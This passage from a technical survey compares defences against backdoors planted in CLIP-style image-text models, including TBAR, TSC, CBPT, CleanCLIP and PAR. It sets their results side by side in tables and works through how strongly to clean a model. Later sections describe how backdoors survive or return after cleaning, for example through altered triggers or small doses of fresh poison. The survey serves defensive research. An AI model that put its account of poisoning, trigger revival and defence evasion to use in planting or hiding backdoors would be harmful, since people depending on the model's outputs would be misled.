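The label estimate can be wrong, as it was for SIG. The recovered pattern made the backdoored ViT-B/32 model predict "television", but it did the same to the original clean model. Abdelraheem and colleagues found the real target, "banana", by checking which class's scores differed most between the two models. TBAR then reduced the attack success rate from 99.0% to 5.4%. However, a defender who has the clean original for comparison could usually use that model instead.

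### Is the backdoor separate from the rest of the model?

TBAR depends on weight disentanglement, which here means that the clean and triggered behaviours respond to different directions in weight space. In a fully disentangled model, adding both a clean vector and a trigger vector to the pretrained weights has the same effect on clean images as adding only the clean vector, and the same effect on triggered images as adding only the trigger vector.

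To test this, Abdelraheem and colleagues subtracted the trigger vector from the total change between the pretrained and backdoored weights, and treated the remainder as the clean vector. They scaled the trigger vector so that removing it reduced attack success to zero. They applied the vectors at many strengths and counted how often the combined model's predictions differed from those of the single-vector models. Disagreement was low over a wide range of strengths.

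Part of this test repeats the removal experiment. At full strength, the combined model is the backdoored model and the clean-vector model is the repaired model, so their agreement on clean images only confirms that the repair preserved most predictions. The comparison on triggered images adds new evidence because it tests whether the trigger vector can create a backdoor in a pretrained model that never had one.

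Moving vectors between models provides better evidence. Abdelraheem and colleagues calculated trigger vectors from a model fine-tuned on ImageNet and subtracted them from models fine-tuned on two other datasets with the same triggers. On CIFAR100, where the target label was also the same, attack success fell from almost 100% to at most 0.5%. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, attack success fell to between 1% and 5% even though the target label was different, which should not have happened if the vector only linked the trigger to one label.

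The separation is incomplete, though. For the Blended attack, the transferred vector lowered accuracy on SUN397 from 74.8% to 62.9%. For the BadNet attack on a convolutional ConvNeXt model, even a vector calculated from the same SUN397 model lowered accuracy by almost 10 points.

These backdoors were all added by fine-tuning a clean pretrained model, so the results don't show whether a backdoor learned from the start of pretraining would be equally separate.

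### How TSC leaves the backdoor behind

Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC) needs no estimate of the trigger or the target. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) built it on two properties of neural networks.

The first is permutation invariance. Suppose a layer has one neuron that responds to yellow and another that responds to the trigger. Swapping the two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change the network's output for any image. But averaging the original weights with the swapped ones produces a different network, in which both neurons respond partly to yellow and partly to the trigger.

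The second property is mode connectivity. It is often possible to join two trained networks by a curved path through weight space along which the loss stays low. Every point on the path is a complete network with its own weights:

$$
\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\theta_M+t^2\theta_B
$$

Training keeps the networks at the two ends, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, fixed and adjusts only $\theta_M$, which sets the path's shape. Each step samples a random position $t$ between 0 and 1, takes the network at that point on the path, computes that network's loss on clean data, and updates $\theta_M$ to reduce it.

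An earlier method, mode connectivity repair (MCR), joined the backdoored model to a slightly fine-tuned copy. The two networks were so similar that the backdoor often survived along the whole path. TSC makes the ends less alike in two stages:

1. Rearrange a copy's neurons so that their activations match the original's as little as possible. Train a path between the two networks on clean data and take a network from partway along it.
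2. Rearrange that network's neurons to match the original again. Train a second path between it and the backdoored model, and take a network from partway along that one.

The models at both ends of the first path contain the backdoor, but between them, blending mismatched neurons disrupts both the backdoor and the model's ordinary abilities. Training on clean data then rebuilds the ordinary abilities, and nothing in that data trains the model to rebuild the backdoor. PAR relies on much the same idea. The second stage of TSC recovers some of the lost accuracy.

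For CLIP, Peng and colleagues repeated both stages twice and always took the network at $t=0.25$. That network is 56% the starting model, 38% the trained $\theta_M$ and 6% the network at the far end, according to the formula.

They also prove a theorem about the loss along such paths, but it only compares upper limits. Mismatched ends allow a higher loss on triggered images but don't guarantee one, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments. Mismatched ends also allow a higher loss on clean images, which is why TSC needs its second stage.

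### TSC's results on CLIP

Peng and colleagues tested TSC on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model after backdooring its image encoder with BadEncoder, using "truck" as the target. They cleaned the model with MSCOCO, which has about 120,000 images, each with five captions. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings.

| Test | No cleaning | MCR | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10, zero-shot | 94.1 / 99.9 | 91.5 / 99.9 | 90.3 / 0.9 |
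| Food101, zero-shot | 67.7 / 100.0 | 66.5 / 99.6 | 61.7 / 0.3 |
| VOC2007, zero-shot | 71.2 / 99.9 | 70.1 / 99.1 | 75.1 / 1.5 |
| STL10, linear probe | 97.1 / 99.3 | 96.4 / 99.9 | 94.2 / 0.7 |
| Food101, linear probe | 72.6 / 97.9 | 72.4 / 96.6 | 69.3 / 1.0 |
| VOC2007, linear probe | 76.1 / 99.8 | 75.5 / 99.9 | 78.4 / 0.3 |

TSC reduced the attack success rate to 1.5% or less in every test, while MCR barely reduced it. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 6 points on Food101 but rose by 4 on VOC2007, probably because VOC2007's everyday objects resemble the MSCOCO photographs used for cleaning.

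Peng and colleagues also tested TSC on traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, using image encoders trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that uses no captions. For an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, attack success fell from 99.8% to 6.5% and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 69.5%.

BadEncoder is a fairly easy test for CLIP, since CleanCLIP also removed it almost completely in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Testing TSC on BadCLIP, or comparing it with CleanCLIP or PAR on the same model, would better show how useful it is.

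Peng and colleagues tested TSC against an attack they designed to defeat it. They trained backdoored models so that the path to a rearranged copy would also preserve the backdoor. TSC still reduced attack success to below 10% in ordinary classifiers and SimCLR encoders.

TSC also takes a lot of compute. Peng and colleagues list 200 epochs of training per path, and two rounds require four paths. If those figures are right, that is 800 passes through MSCOCO, or about 96 million images, roughly a hundred times as many as in CleanCLIP's default repair.

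### Moving the captions instead of the images

*Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most limited change of the three. Its method, CBPT, replaces the words around each class name, such as "a photo of a", with a separate set of trainable vectors for each class. The text encoder turns these vectors and the class name into an embedding as usual, and neither encoder's weights change.

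This can stop an attack because zero-shot classification depends only on which caption's embedding is closest to the image's. Suppose that in a two-dimensional embedding space, real bananas lie at 0°, triggered images at 70°, the banana caption at 40° and the dog caption at 130°. The boundary is halfway between the captions, at 85°, so the model classifies triggered images as bananas. Moving the banana caption to 0° moves the boundary to 65°. The model then classifies triggered images as dogs, even though their embeddings haven't moved. It still classifies real bananas correctly.

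This works only if there is a gap between the embeddings of triggered images and those of real examples of the target. Kong and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a BadCLIP model and found such a gap, even though that attack is designed to close it.

Training the prompts requires substitutes for triggered images. For each clean image, the method finds the wrong class whose caption is closest and calculates noise that moves the image towards real photographs of that class. It then trains the prompts on both the clean and the altered images, with one part of the loss pushing the altered images away from the wrong class.

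That class does not have to be the attacker's target. Kong and colleagues rely on the observation that, in a backdoored model, adversarial noise tends to produce embeddings similar to those of triggered images.

Kong and colleagues used up to 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 for ImageNet. They tested a ResNet-50 model against seven attacks, including TrojVQA, which needs a trigger in both the image and the text:

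| Attack | No cleaning | CleanCLIP | CBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 58.8 / 96.5 | 57.8 / 19.4 | 58.9 / 0.1 |
| Blended | 59.1 / 97.6 | 57.8 / 8.1 | 59.1 / 0.3 |
| SIG | 59.3 / 77.7 | 58.7 / 18.4 | 59.0 / 1.0 |
| SSBA | 58.3 / 41.7 | 58.1 / 0.7 | 58.5 / 0.2 |
| WaNet | 59.2 / 86.0 | 58.7 / 26.5 | 59.2 / 0.4 |
| TrojVQA | 58.7 / 97.9 | 57.9 / 45.8 | 58.1 / 0.3 |
| BadCLIP | 58.7 / 98.8 | 57.7 / 94.4 | 59.2 / 0.5 |

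With CBPT, the attack success rate was 1% or less in every case, with almost no loss of accuracy. The accuracy comparison somewhat favours CBPT, because its prompts were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and the untuned model was not. Prompt tuning on clean images normally raises accuracy, and this gain may hide a loss of accuracy caused by the defence.

### What happens without the tuned prompts

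CBPT leaves the backdoor in the encoder. A triggered image has exactly the same embedding before and after the repair, so the original backdoor works again for anyone who goes back to ordinary captions. For BadCLIP, this raises the attack success rate from 0.5% to 98.8%.

The tuned prompts cover only a fixed list of classes. A person who types "a ripe banana on a table" into an image search is not using a tuned prompt, so triggered images can still appear in the results. A developer who adds a new class has to tune a prompt for it.

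Systems that use only the image encoder, such as classifiers trained on its embeddings, get no protection. A chatbot that takes its visual input from the encoder would also receive the altered embeddings, but its response would depend on the rest of the system.

Prompt tuning repaired the model more completely in Jindal and colleagues' experiments with CLIP-Inspector because the attacker had put the backdoor in the prompt network. A defender therefore needs to know which part of the model the attacker changed before relying on a prompt-based repair.

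### Choosing between the three

| Method | What the defender needs | What changes | Uses with measured protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBAR | Triggered pairs, or a recovered trigger and its label | The model's weights | Zero-shot classification |
| TSC | Clean data (120,000 captioned images for CLIP) and the original training method | The model's weights | Zero-shot classification and classifiers trained on the image encoder |
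| CBPT | Up to 16 labelled images per class | The class prompts | Classification among those classes |

TBAR is the best choice for a defender who has found the poisoned pairs. In tests where the trigger was known, it removed every backdoor with little loss of accuracy. It should also work for retrieval and other uses because it changes the encoders themselves. However, Abdelraheem and colleagues measured only classification, so a defender would need to test retrieval separately.

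The choice is harder when the trigger is unknown, because TBAR then depends on the inversion method, and DECREE misses BadCLIP. TSC doesn't depend on inversion, but Peng and colleagues tested it on CLIP against only one attack. Kong and colleagues tested CBPT against the widest range of attacks, and it is a reasonable option for a company that runs one classifier with a fixed list of classes. CBPT needs the encoders' weights to calculate the noise and train the prompts, so a company that can only call CLIP through someone else's service can't use it.

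## Choosing how hard to clean without losing zero-shot accuracy

Every method that retrains or edits the encoders has a setting that controls how much it changes the model. Stronger settings usually remove more of the backdoor, but they also lower accuracy on ordinary images.

### Why removal costs accuracy

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't target the weights behind the backdoor. CleanCLIP and PAR therefore change the weights broadly enough to disrupt an association that could be anywhere in the network. The model uses the same weights to tell dog breeds apart and read street signs, so changing them also weakens those abilities.

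Training on the trusted data repairs only part of this damage. If no trusted caption mentions a species of fish, the contrastive loss does little to restore the model's link between that species' name and photographs of it. Repeated repairs also reduce accuracy further. Singh and colleagues cleaned a ResNet-50 model with PAR, backdoored it again and cleaned it a second time. The first repair lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 53.5%, and the second from 53.7% to 48.2%.

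### The controls

Four settings matter most for fine-tuning without a known trigger: the weight λ₂ on CleanCLIP's self-supervised losses, the distance threshold τ in PAR, the learning rate, and the number of training steps. More epochs or smaller batches increase the number of steps. Raising τ from its default of 2.15 to 2.3 lowers the required mean cosine similarity between old and new embeddings from −0.075 to −0.15.

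Raising λ₂ mainly changes the direction of AdamW's steps, so a larger value does not simply mean more cleaning. AdamW scales its updates so that multiplying the whole loss by ten would hardly change them. The learning rate and the number of steps have more influence on how far the weights move.

### How to draw and read a trade-off curve

To see what a control does, a defender can plot the results of several repairs:

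1. Choose one control and keep the others fixed.
2. Repair the same backdoored model several times, with a different value each time.
3. Measure clean accuracy and attack success rate after each repair.
4. Plot accuracy on the horizontal axis and attack success on the vertical axis, and include the uncleaned model.

The best results are at the bottom right. The defender should compare two methods by their attack success rates at the same accuracy. A setting is not worth considering if another gives both higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate.

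Singh and colleagues ran CleanCLIP with five settings on the ResNet-50 model with the BadNet-Stripes trigger. The cells give clean performance / attack success rate, in percent, and retrieval counts the top five captions:

| Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | ImageNet | MSCOCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | – | 57.6 / 99.8 | 73.1 / 99.9 |
| 1e-5 | 5 | 256 | 55.5 / 89.1 | 71.6 / 85.6 |
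| 2e-5 | 5 | 512 | 54.6 / 79.3 | 70.8 / 71.3 |
| 2e-5 | 5 | 256 | 53.0 / 62.3 | 69.7 / 52.1 |
| 3e-5 | 5 | 256 | 49.8 / 16.8 | 67.2 / 18.2 |
| 2e-5 | 10 | 256 | 49.7 / 33.0 | 67.8 / 31.4 |

Raising the learning rate worked better than training for longer. Five epochs at 3e-5 gave the same ImageNet accuracy as ten epochs at 2e-5, with half the attack success rate and half the computation. These appear to be single runs, so the size of the gap in attack success is uncertain.

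Stronger cleaning also lowers attack success more for each point of accuracy lost. At a learning rate of 1e-5, the repair lowered attack success by about 5 points per point of accuracy lost. Raising the rate from 1e-5 to 2e-5 lowered attack success by about 11 points for each further point of accuracy lost, and raising it from 2e-5 to 3e-5 lowered it by about 14. A cautious repair can therefore be a poor choice, because it reduces accuracy and leaves most of the backdoor in place.

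A defender can't plot this curve for an unknown trigger, but can plant several known backdoors in a clean model of the same type and find a setting that works on all of them. Singh and colleagues similarly tuned every method on one model and trigger, then reused the settings elsewhere. The results varied widely, so testing with one trigger is not enough.

Another option is to set a limit on accuracy loss in advance. When Abdelraheem and colleagues used TBAR with a reconstructed trigger, they required the model to keep 90% of its accuracy for ViT-B/32 and 98% for ViT-L/14. For the Blended attack on ViT-B/32, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 55.6%, almost to the limit. Such a limit does not measure how much of the backdoor remains.

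### What happens when λ₂ increases

Bansal and colleagues tried λ₂ values of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on their CC3M model with the Blended trigger, keeping the other settings at their defaults. The attack success rate fell with every increase, while accuracy hardly changed. On this evidence, a defender might as well choose a high value.

The same control failed against BadNet-Stripes. When Singh and colleagues raised the weight as far as 1,000 on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, accuracy fell but the attack success rate stayed roughly constant. At that weight, the model trains almost entirely on the self-supervised losses, which alone had removed all four standard backdoors in Bansal and colleagues' ablation. The two experiments used different models as well as different triggers, so the trigger may not fully explain the difference.

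Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP removes backdoors only by damaging the original model, through a high learning rate, and that its self-supervised losses contribute nothing. Their sweeps support this for BadNet-Stripes. As a general claim, it conflicts with a comparison by Abdelraheem and colleagues, who fine-tuned two OpenAI models with the contrastive loss alone and with CleanCLIP:

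| Trigger | ViT-B/32, contrastive only | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-L/14, contrastive only | ViT-L/14, CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 51.4 / 13.7 | 51.4 / 4.1 | 69.7 / 58.0 | 69.0 / 1.4 |
| Blended | 51.8 / 2.0 | 51.0 / 0.05 | 69.3 / 14.3 | 69.3 / 0.3 |
| WaNet | 51.6 / 0.05 | 51.1 / 0.04 | 70.7 / 37.7 | 70.6 / 0.1 |

On ViT-B/32, contrastive fine-tuning alone removed most of each backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 10 points. That fits the idea that large enough changes to the weights will disrupt a backdoor whatever loss function is used. On ViT-L/14, however, CleanCLIP's self-supervised losses clearly helped. The BadNet trigger still worked 58% of the time after contrastive fine-tuning but only 1.4% of the time after CleanCLIP, with almost the same accuracy.

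A reasonable approach is to raise λ₂ moderately, perhaps to 8, but not to rely on it. If attack success stays high in a rehearsal, the defender should raise the learning rate or switch methods.

### What happens when τ increases

PAR's threshold gave better results than λ₂ against BadNet-Stripes on the same ResNet-50 model. At the default of 2.15, the trigger still worked 42.4% of the time. Singh and colleagues report that higher thresholds removed the backdoor completely, with either real or synthetic trusted data. They describe the extra loss of accuracy as small but show it only in a plot.

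Their results on ViT-B/32 are less encouraging. With BadNet-Stripes, a threshold of 2.3 still left an attack success rate of about 41%, as the section on trusted data described. They also tried the higher thresholds on Blended-Triangles, with these results in percent:

| Measure | τ = 2.15 | τ = 2.25 | τ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean accuracy | 54.9 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| ImageNet, attack success | 15.6 | 14.7 | 12.1 |
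| MSCOCO retrieval, clean images | 70.2 | 68.3 | 67.6 |
| MSCOCO retrieval, attack success | 91.5 | 94.0 | 89.2 |

For retrieval, the higher thresholds lowered performance on clean images and had almost no effect on the attack. Even higher thresholds might have worked, but nothing in the table suggests they would. A defender who sees no improvement across two or three settings should probably try a different method before giving up more accuracy.

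### ImageNet accuracy can hide damage

Most papers report the cost of cleaning as lost accuracy on ImageNet. The loss on other tasks can be much larger or smaller. The table shows how many percentage points several repairs cost on ImageNet and on a second task:

| Model and backdoor | Repair | ImageNet loss | Second task | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, BadNet | CleanCLIP | 10.3 | CIFAR100 | 15.4 |
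| ViT-B/32, BadNet | CleanCLIP | 10.3 | SUN397 | 6.7 |
| ViT-B/32, Blended-Stripes | CleanCLIP | 4.7 | MSCOCO, top caption | 1.5 |
| ViT-B/32, Blended-Stripes | PAR | 5.1 | MSCOCO, top caption | 7.5 |
| SigLIP, BadNet-Stripes | PAR | 4.7 | MSCOCO, top five | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14, BadNet-Stripes | PAR | 7.7 | MSCOCO, top five | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50, no backdoor | PAR | 5.3 | MSCOCO, top five | 2.8 |

Abdelraheem and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR100, a set of tiny pictures of everyday objects and animals, and SUN397, a set of scene photographs. CleanCLIP lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 48.4% on CIFAR100 and from 63.2% to 56.5% on SUN397. On ImageNet, it fell from 61.7% to 51.4%. TBAR left accuracy at 63.9% on CIFAR100, 61.5% on SUN397 and 59% to 60% on ImageNet. Measuring only ImageNet would therefore underestimate CleanCLIP's damage on CIFAR100 and overestimate it on SUN397. Accuracy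 may have fallen most on CIFAR100 because its images are only 32 pixels wide, and the web photographs used for cleaning would do little to restore the model's ability to recognise such blurry pictures.

The two Blended-Stripes repairs show the risk of choosing a model by its ImageNet score. Singh and colleagues got 55.0% ImageNet accuracy with CleanCLIP and 54.6% with PAR, but the CleanCLIP model ranked a correct caption first for 45.9% of clean images and the PAR model for only 39.9%. PAR removed much more of the backdoor, so it may still be the better choice, but it hurt image search more than the ImageNet figures suggest.

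Strong augmentations may cause damage that ImageNet accuracy would hardly reveal. Singh and colleagues point out that a caption mentioning a colour becomes wrong when augmentation recolours the image. This applies directly to RoCLIP, which matches altered images to captions. CleanCLIP compares altered images only with their originals, but that still trains the encoder to give a red ball and a green ball similar embeddings, which could make it harder to search for "a red ball". ImageNet's class names rarely depend on colour, and none of the tests described here measures colour words separately.

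The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the baseline. Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning had already lowered the accuracy of Abdelraheem and colleagues' model from 63.3% to 61.7%, so the CleanCLIP model was 10 points less accurate than the backdoored model but 12 points less accurate than OpenAI's original. The 12-point loss is the relevant one for someone who could download the original instead.

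### Fine-tuning on labelled images as the extreme case

Supervised fine-tuning removes the backdoor but loses the most generality. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned image encoder on labelled ImageNet photographs and reduced attack success to about 0%. Accuracy was 41% with 50,000 images and 12% to 13% with 5,000.

The training lasted ten epochs at a learning rate of 1e-4, ten times CleanCLIP's default. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the backdoor disappeared even with 5,000 images because the new training overwrote what the encoder had learned in pretraining (catastrophic forgetting). The low accuracy with 5,000 images fits this explanation, but it may also be low because the new classifier needed more training, since ten epochs of so few images are only about 780 steps.

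The 41% is an in-domain accuracy, measured on the same classes and kind of photographs used for fine-tuning, so it is not comparable with the poisoned model's zero-shot accuracy of 19%. When Bansal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image encoder after CleanCLIP, it also reached about 40%. The higher accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from the labels rather than from a better repair.

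That classifier had an attack success rate of 3.7%, so supervised fine-tuning was still the safer of the two. But the classifier can no longer compare images with arbitrary text, which the CleanCLIP model can still do.

### A worked choice between two settings

Suppose a defender is choosing between two of the CleanCLIP settings in the first table. The gentle one uses a learning rate of 2e-5 for five epochs and results in 53.0% accuracy and 62.3% attack success. The aggressive one uses a learning rate of 3e-5 and results in 49.8% accuracy and 16.8% attack success. The system will classify 100,000 images, 0.1% of which contain the trigger.

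| Setting | Errors on the 99,900 clean images | Successful attacks among the 100 triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 46,953 | 62 |
| Aggressive | 50,150 | 17 |

Aggressive cleaning prevents about 45 attacks and causes about 3,200 additional ordinary errors, so it is worthwhile only if one successful attack does more harm than about 70 ordinary errors.

The same calculation works for any two settings. Let $p$ be the share of triggered images, $A$ the clean accuracy, $S$ the attack success rate, and $h$ the harm of one successful attack, counted in ordinary errors. The expected harm per image is

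$$
(1-p)(1-A) + h\,p\,S
$$

and the two settings are equally good when

$$
h = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{gentle}}-A_{\text{aggressive}}}{S_{\text{gentle}}-S_{\text{aggressive}}}
$$

If 0.1% of images contain the trigger, the break-even point is 999 × 0.032 / 0.455, or about 70. It would be about 7 at 1% and about 700 at 0.01%.

In a personal photo search, a successful attack might add an irrelevant picture to the results, which is about as harmful as any other error, so the gentle setting is clearly better. In a filter that blocks violent images, an attacker could use the trigger to pass off a violent image as a banana. One such failure could easily be worse than mislabeling 70 harmless photographs, so the aggressive setting would be better.

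Leaving the model uncleaned is also an option, with 57.6% accuracy and 99.8% attack success. If 0.1% of images contain the trigger, this causes the least harm of the three options when $h$ is below about 94, and the aggressive setting causes the least when $h$ is higher. The gentle setting is never the best choice, because it loses more than half as much accuracy as the aggressive setting but prevents less than half as many attacks. PAR's default setting reached the same 53.0% accuracy with 42.4% attack success. It would be the best of the four for $h$ between about 80 and 125, so a better method can make a moderate repair worthwhile.

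The least reliable number in this calculation is $p$, because an attacker decides how many triggered images to send. If each triggered image has a 16.8% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 84%. When a single success is enough to cause serious harm, even the aggressive setting is too weak, and the defender needs either a different model or a method that leaves far less of the backdoor.

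## Backdoors that remain or return after cleaning

An attack that succeeds on a cleaned model can have four explanations. Cleaning may have removed only part of the backdoor. It may have suppressed the backdoor, so that the original trigger fails although the model still encodes the association. Later training may have brought the backdoor back. Or someone may have poisoned the model again, which would have worked on any model. Different evidence identifies each:

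| Outcome | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Incomplete removal | The original trigger works more often than in a model that never had the backdoor |
| Suppression | The original trigger fails, but a slightly altered one works much more often than the same kind of alteration does in a clean model |
| Return | The attack success rate rises during training on clean data, or after a dose of poison too small to backdoor a clean model |
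| Fresh poisoning | A clean model learns the backdoor just as quickly from the same data |

The comparison with a clean model is essential because adversarial perturbations also fool clean models, and any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data. Most CLIP studies omit this comparison.

### BadCLIP and incomplete removal

BadCLIP is the best-documented backdoor that survives cleaning. Liang and colleagues argue that the patch already places triggered images near captions and photographs of the target, bananas, so planting the backdoor takes only small changes to the weights. They argue that fine-tuning on clean pictures of bananas also conflicts little with those changes.

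The table compares their tests with later ones by Singh and colleagues (clean accuracy / attack success rate, in percent):

| Test | No cleaning | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, ResNet-50, CC3M pairs | 58.6 / 98.8 | 54.5 / 92.5 | 54.0 / 89.6 | – |
| Liang and colleagues, ResNet-50, SBU Captions pairs | 58.6 / 98.8 | – | 49.5 / 87.2 | – |
| Singh and colleagues, ResNet-50, CC3M pairs | 58.6 / 98.8 | – | 53.8 / 40.1 | 53.4 / 30.4 |
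| Singh and colleagues, ViT-B/32, CC3M pairs | 59.9 / 95.0 | – | 55.2 / 19.6 | 54.7 / 18.2 |

For ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues used the patch and poisoned model published with BadCLIP, so the drop from 89.6% to 40.1% comes from the cleaning and not from a weaker attack. They attribute the drop to their choice of training settings, but they also had 250,000 trusted pairs instead of 100,000, which may have helped. For ViT-B/32, they made the patch and poisoned the model themselves, so the lower rates there could partly reflect a weaker backdoor.

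In five papers that used CleanCLIP on a ResNet-50 with the BadCLIP backdoor, the attack success rate after cleaning ranged from 40% to 94%. InverTune and TBAR, which train on a recovered or known trigger, reduced it to 0.5% or less in their developers' tests. BadCLIP seems much harder to remove with broad fine-tuning than with methods that target its trigger.

An ablation supports the developers' explanation. After CleanCLIP, the attack succeeded 74.5% of the time when Liang and colleagues had aligned the trigger only with the target's captions, 65.2% when they had aligned it only with real images, and 87.6% when they had done both.

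Attack success can also understate how much of a backdoor remains. After PAR, the ResNet-50 model ranked a correct MSCOCO caption first for 45.3% of clean images but only 23.2% of triggered ones. The trigger patch covers only 0.5% of the image, so it can hardly be hiding the subject. The attack's target, banana, appeared among the top five captions for 31.2% of triggered images, which is too few to explain the whole gap. The patch apparently still disrupts caption ranking for many images that the model no longer matches with bananas. However, its developers optimised it against a clean CLIP model, so it might cause some of these errors even without a backdoor.

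*BadCLIP++*, a 2026 successor to BadCLIP from Liang and colleagues, is designed to persist through continued fine-tuning. They report attack success above 99.9% under nineteen defences, but this is the attackers' own figure, and the original BadCLIP looked much weaker once another team tuned the cleaning. They also claim to prove persistence, but the abstract describes an upper limit on attack success that does not increase. Guaranteeing that the backdoor survives would require a lower limit.

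### Altered triggers and suppressed backdoors

An attacker whose trigger stops working can try a modified one. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested whether a small change to the trigger would make it work again on cleaned models. The same change had to work for all images and could alter each colour value by at most 5% of its range.

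Most of their experiments used ordinary image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes and no text encoder. They also tested OpenAI's CLIP model, with these attack success rates on ImageNet:

| Attack | No cleaning | CleanCLIP, original trigger | CleanCLIP, altered trigger | Altered trigger, attacker lacks the cleaned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 96.7 | 17.3 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Blended | 97.7 | 18.6 | 89.6 | 72.7 |
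| SIG | 77.7 | 21.7 | 87.0 | 82.6 |
| TrojVQA | 98.2 | 49.8 | 87.4 | 78.3 |
| Average | 92.6 | 26.8 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

Altering the trigger tripled the attack's average success rate. Most of that gain remained when the attacker worked out the alteration on a different cleaned model, so keeping the cleaned model's weights secret would offer limited protection. In models fine-tuned with the contrastive loss alone, altering the trigger raised the average from 56.8% to 92.1%.

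The CLIP results don't establish Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that backdoors lie dormant in cleaned models. CleanCLIP had left every one of these backdoors partly working before the experiment began. The altered SIG trigger also worked better on the cleaned model than the original trigger had worked before cleaning, which suggests that the alteration does more than revive the old backdoor. It may act partly as an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Running the same search on a CLIP model that never had a backdoor would have measured this effect, but the paper doesn't include that control.

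It does have one for image classifiers:

| Classifier and dataset | Clean models | Cleaned models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 |

The cleaned models were more vulnerable in all four cases, by 9 to 31 points, but the attack also succeeded 62% of the time on average in models with no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the success rate in models cleaned with i-BAU rose from 6.8% to 84.8%. Clean models reached the same rate, so the rise is not evidence that i-BAU had left a suppressed backdoor.

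Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the classifiers. They identified the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the backdoored model and measured how similar their responses to triggered images were in the cleaned model. Writing $S_{D,A}$ for the similarity between the cleaned and backdoored models in a given layer, and $S_{C,A}$ for the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one, their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

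$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}
$$

The coefficient averages over the network's N layers, and $S_{A,A}$ is the backdoored model's similarity to itself. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.8 for the cleaned model and 0.4 for the clean model, that layer scores (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

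The coefficient stayed high in many classifiers whose attack success rate was near zero, and models with higher coefficients were usually easier to attack with an altered trigger. The coefficient is better evidence of suppression than the altered triggers alone because it is measured against a clean model, which scores zero. Calculating it requires the real trigger and a clean model, so few defenders could use it. The paper reports no coefficients for CLIP.

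Results also depend on the cleaning method. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) introduces a method that switches off parts of the network. It reports that, in a similar test on traffic-sign classifiers, the revived attack succeeded less than 50% of the time in half of the scenarios.

CBPT is the clearest case of backdoor suppression in CLIP. It leaves the backdoor in the image encoder, so the original trigger works again as soon as someone uses ordinary captions. The evidence is less direct for methods that retrain the encoders. For example, after cleaning with CleanerCLIP, BadCLIP's target class was still among the top ten far more often than chance would explain.

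### How quickly a cleaned model relearns the backdoor

A cleaned model that still encodes a backdoor should need very little poisoned data to relearn it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. None of their experiments used CLIP.

One study trained cleaned models for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the target label. For every practical cleaning method tested, the cleaned models quickly regained the backdoor. Models cleaned with ANP and FST, two of the best methods before this test, returned to average attack success rates of about 82% and 85%. Models that had never had the backdoor kept low rates after the same training. The images with the trigger were therefore too few to plant a new backdoor,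 so the cleaned models must have kept something from the old one.

As a second control, Min and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on real triggered images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, its average attack success rate was 1.3% after this repair and only 2.2% after the retraining. This suggests that a backdoor can be removed lastingly, at least when the defender knows the trigger. Fine-tuning on reconstructed triggers also reduced attack success to a low level at first, but the effect was less durable.

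This matters for CLIP because InverTune relies on reconstructed triggers, while TBAR can use real ones. The classifier results suggest that repairs using real triggered images would last longer, but nobody seems to have tested either method this way.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each cleaned model with those of the backdoored model it came from. With ordinary cleaning methods, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored model's share of the mixture was somewhat more than half. With the repair that used real triggers, attack success stayed at 2% or less until that share exceeded about 80%. They conclude that ordinary cleaning leaves the model so close to the backdoored one that a little training can restore the backdoor.

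Min and colleagues' own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), is designed to move the model further from the backdoored weights. It starts from reconstructed triggers. At each step, it calculates the update at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights, so training has to make that point safe as well. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, attack success rose from 2.2% after PAM to 4.6% after the retraining. Min and colleagues say the average stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets, but their table gives 7.5% for Tiny ImageNet, which is still far below the rates for the other methods.

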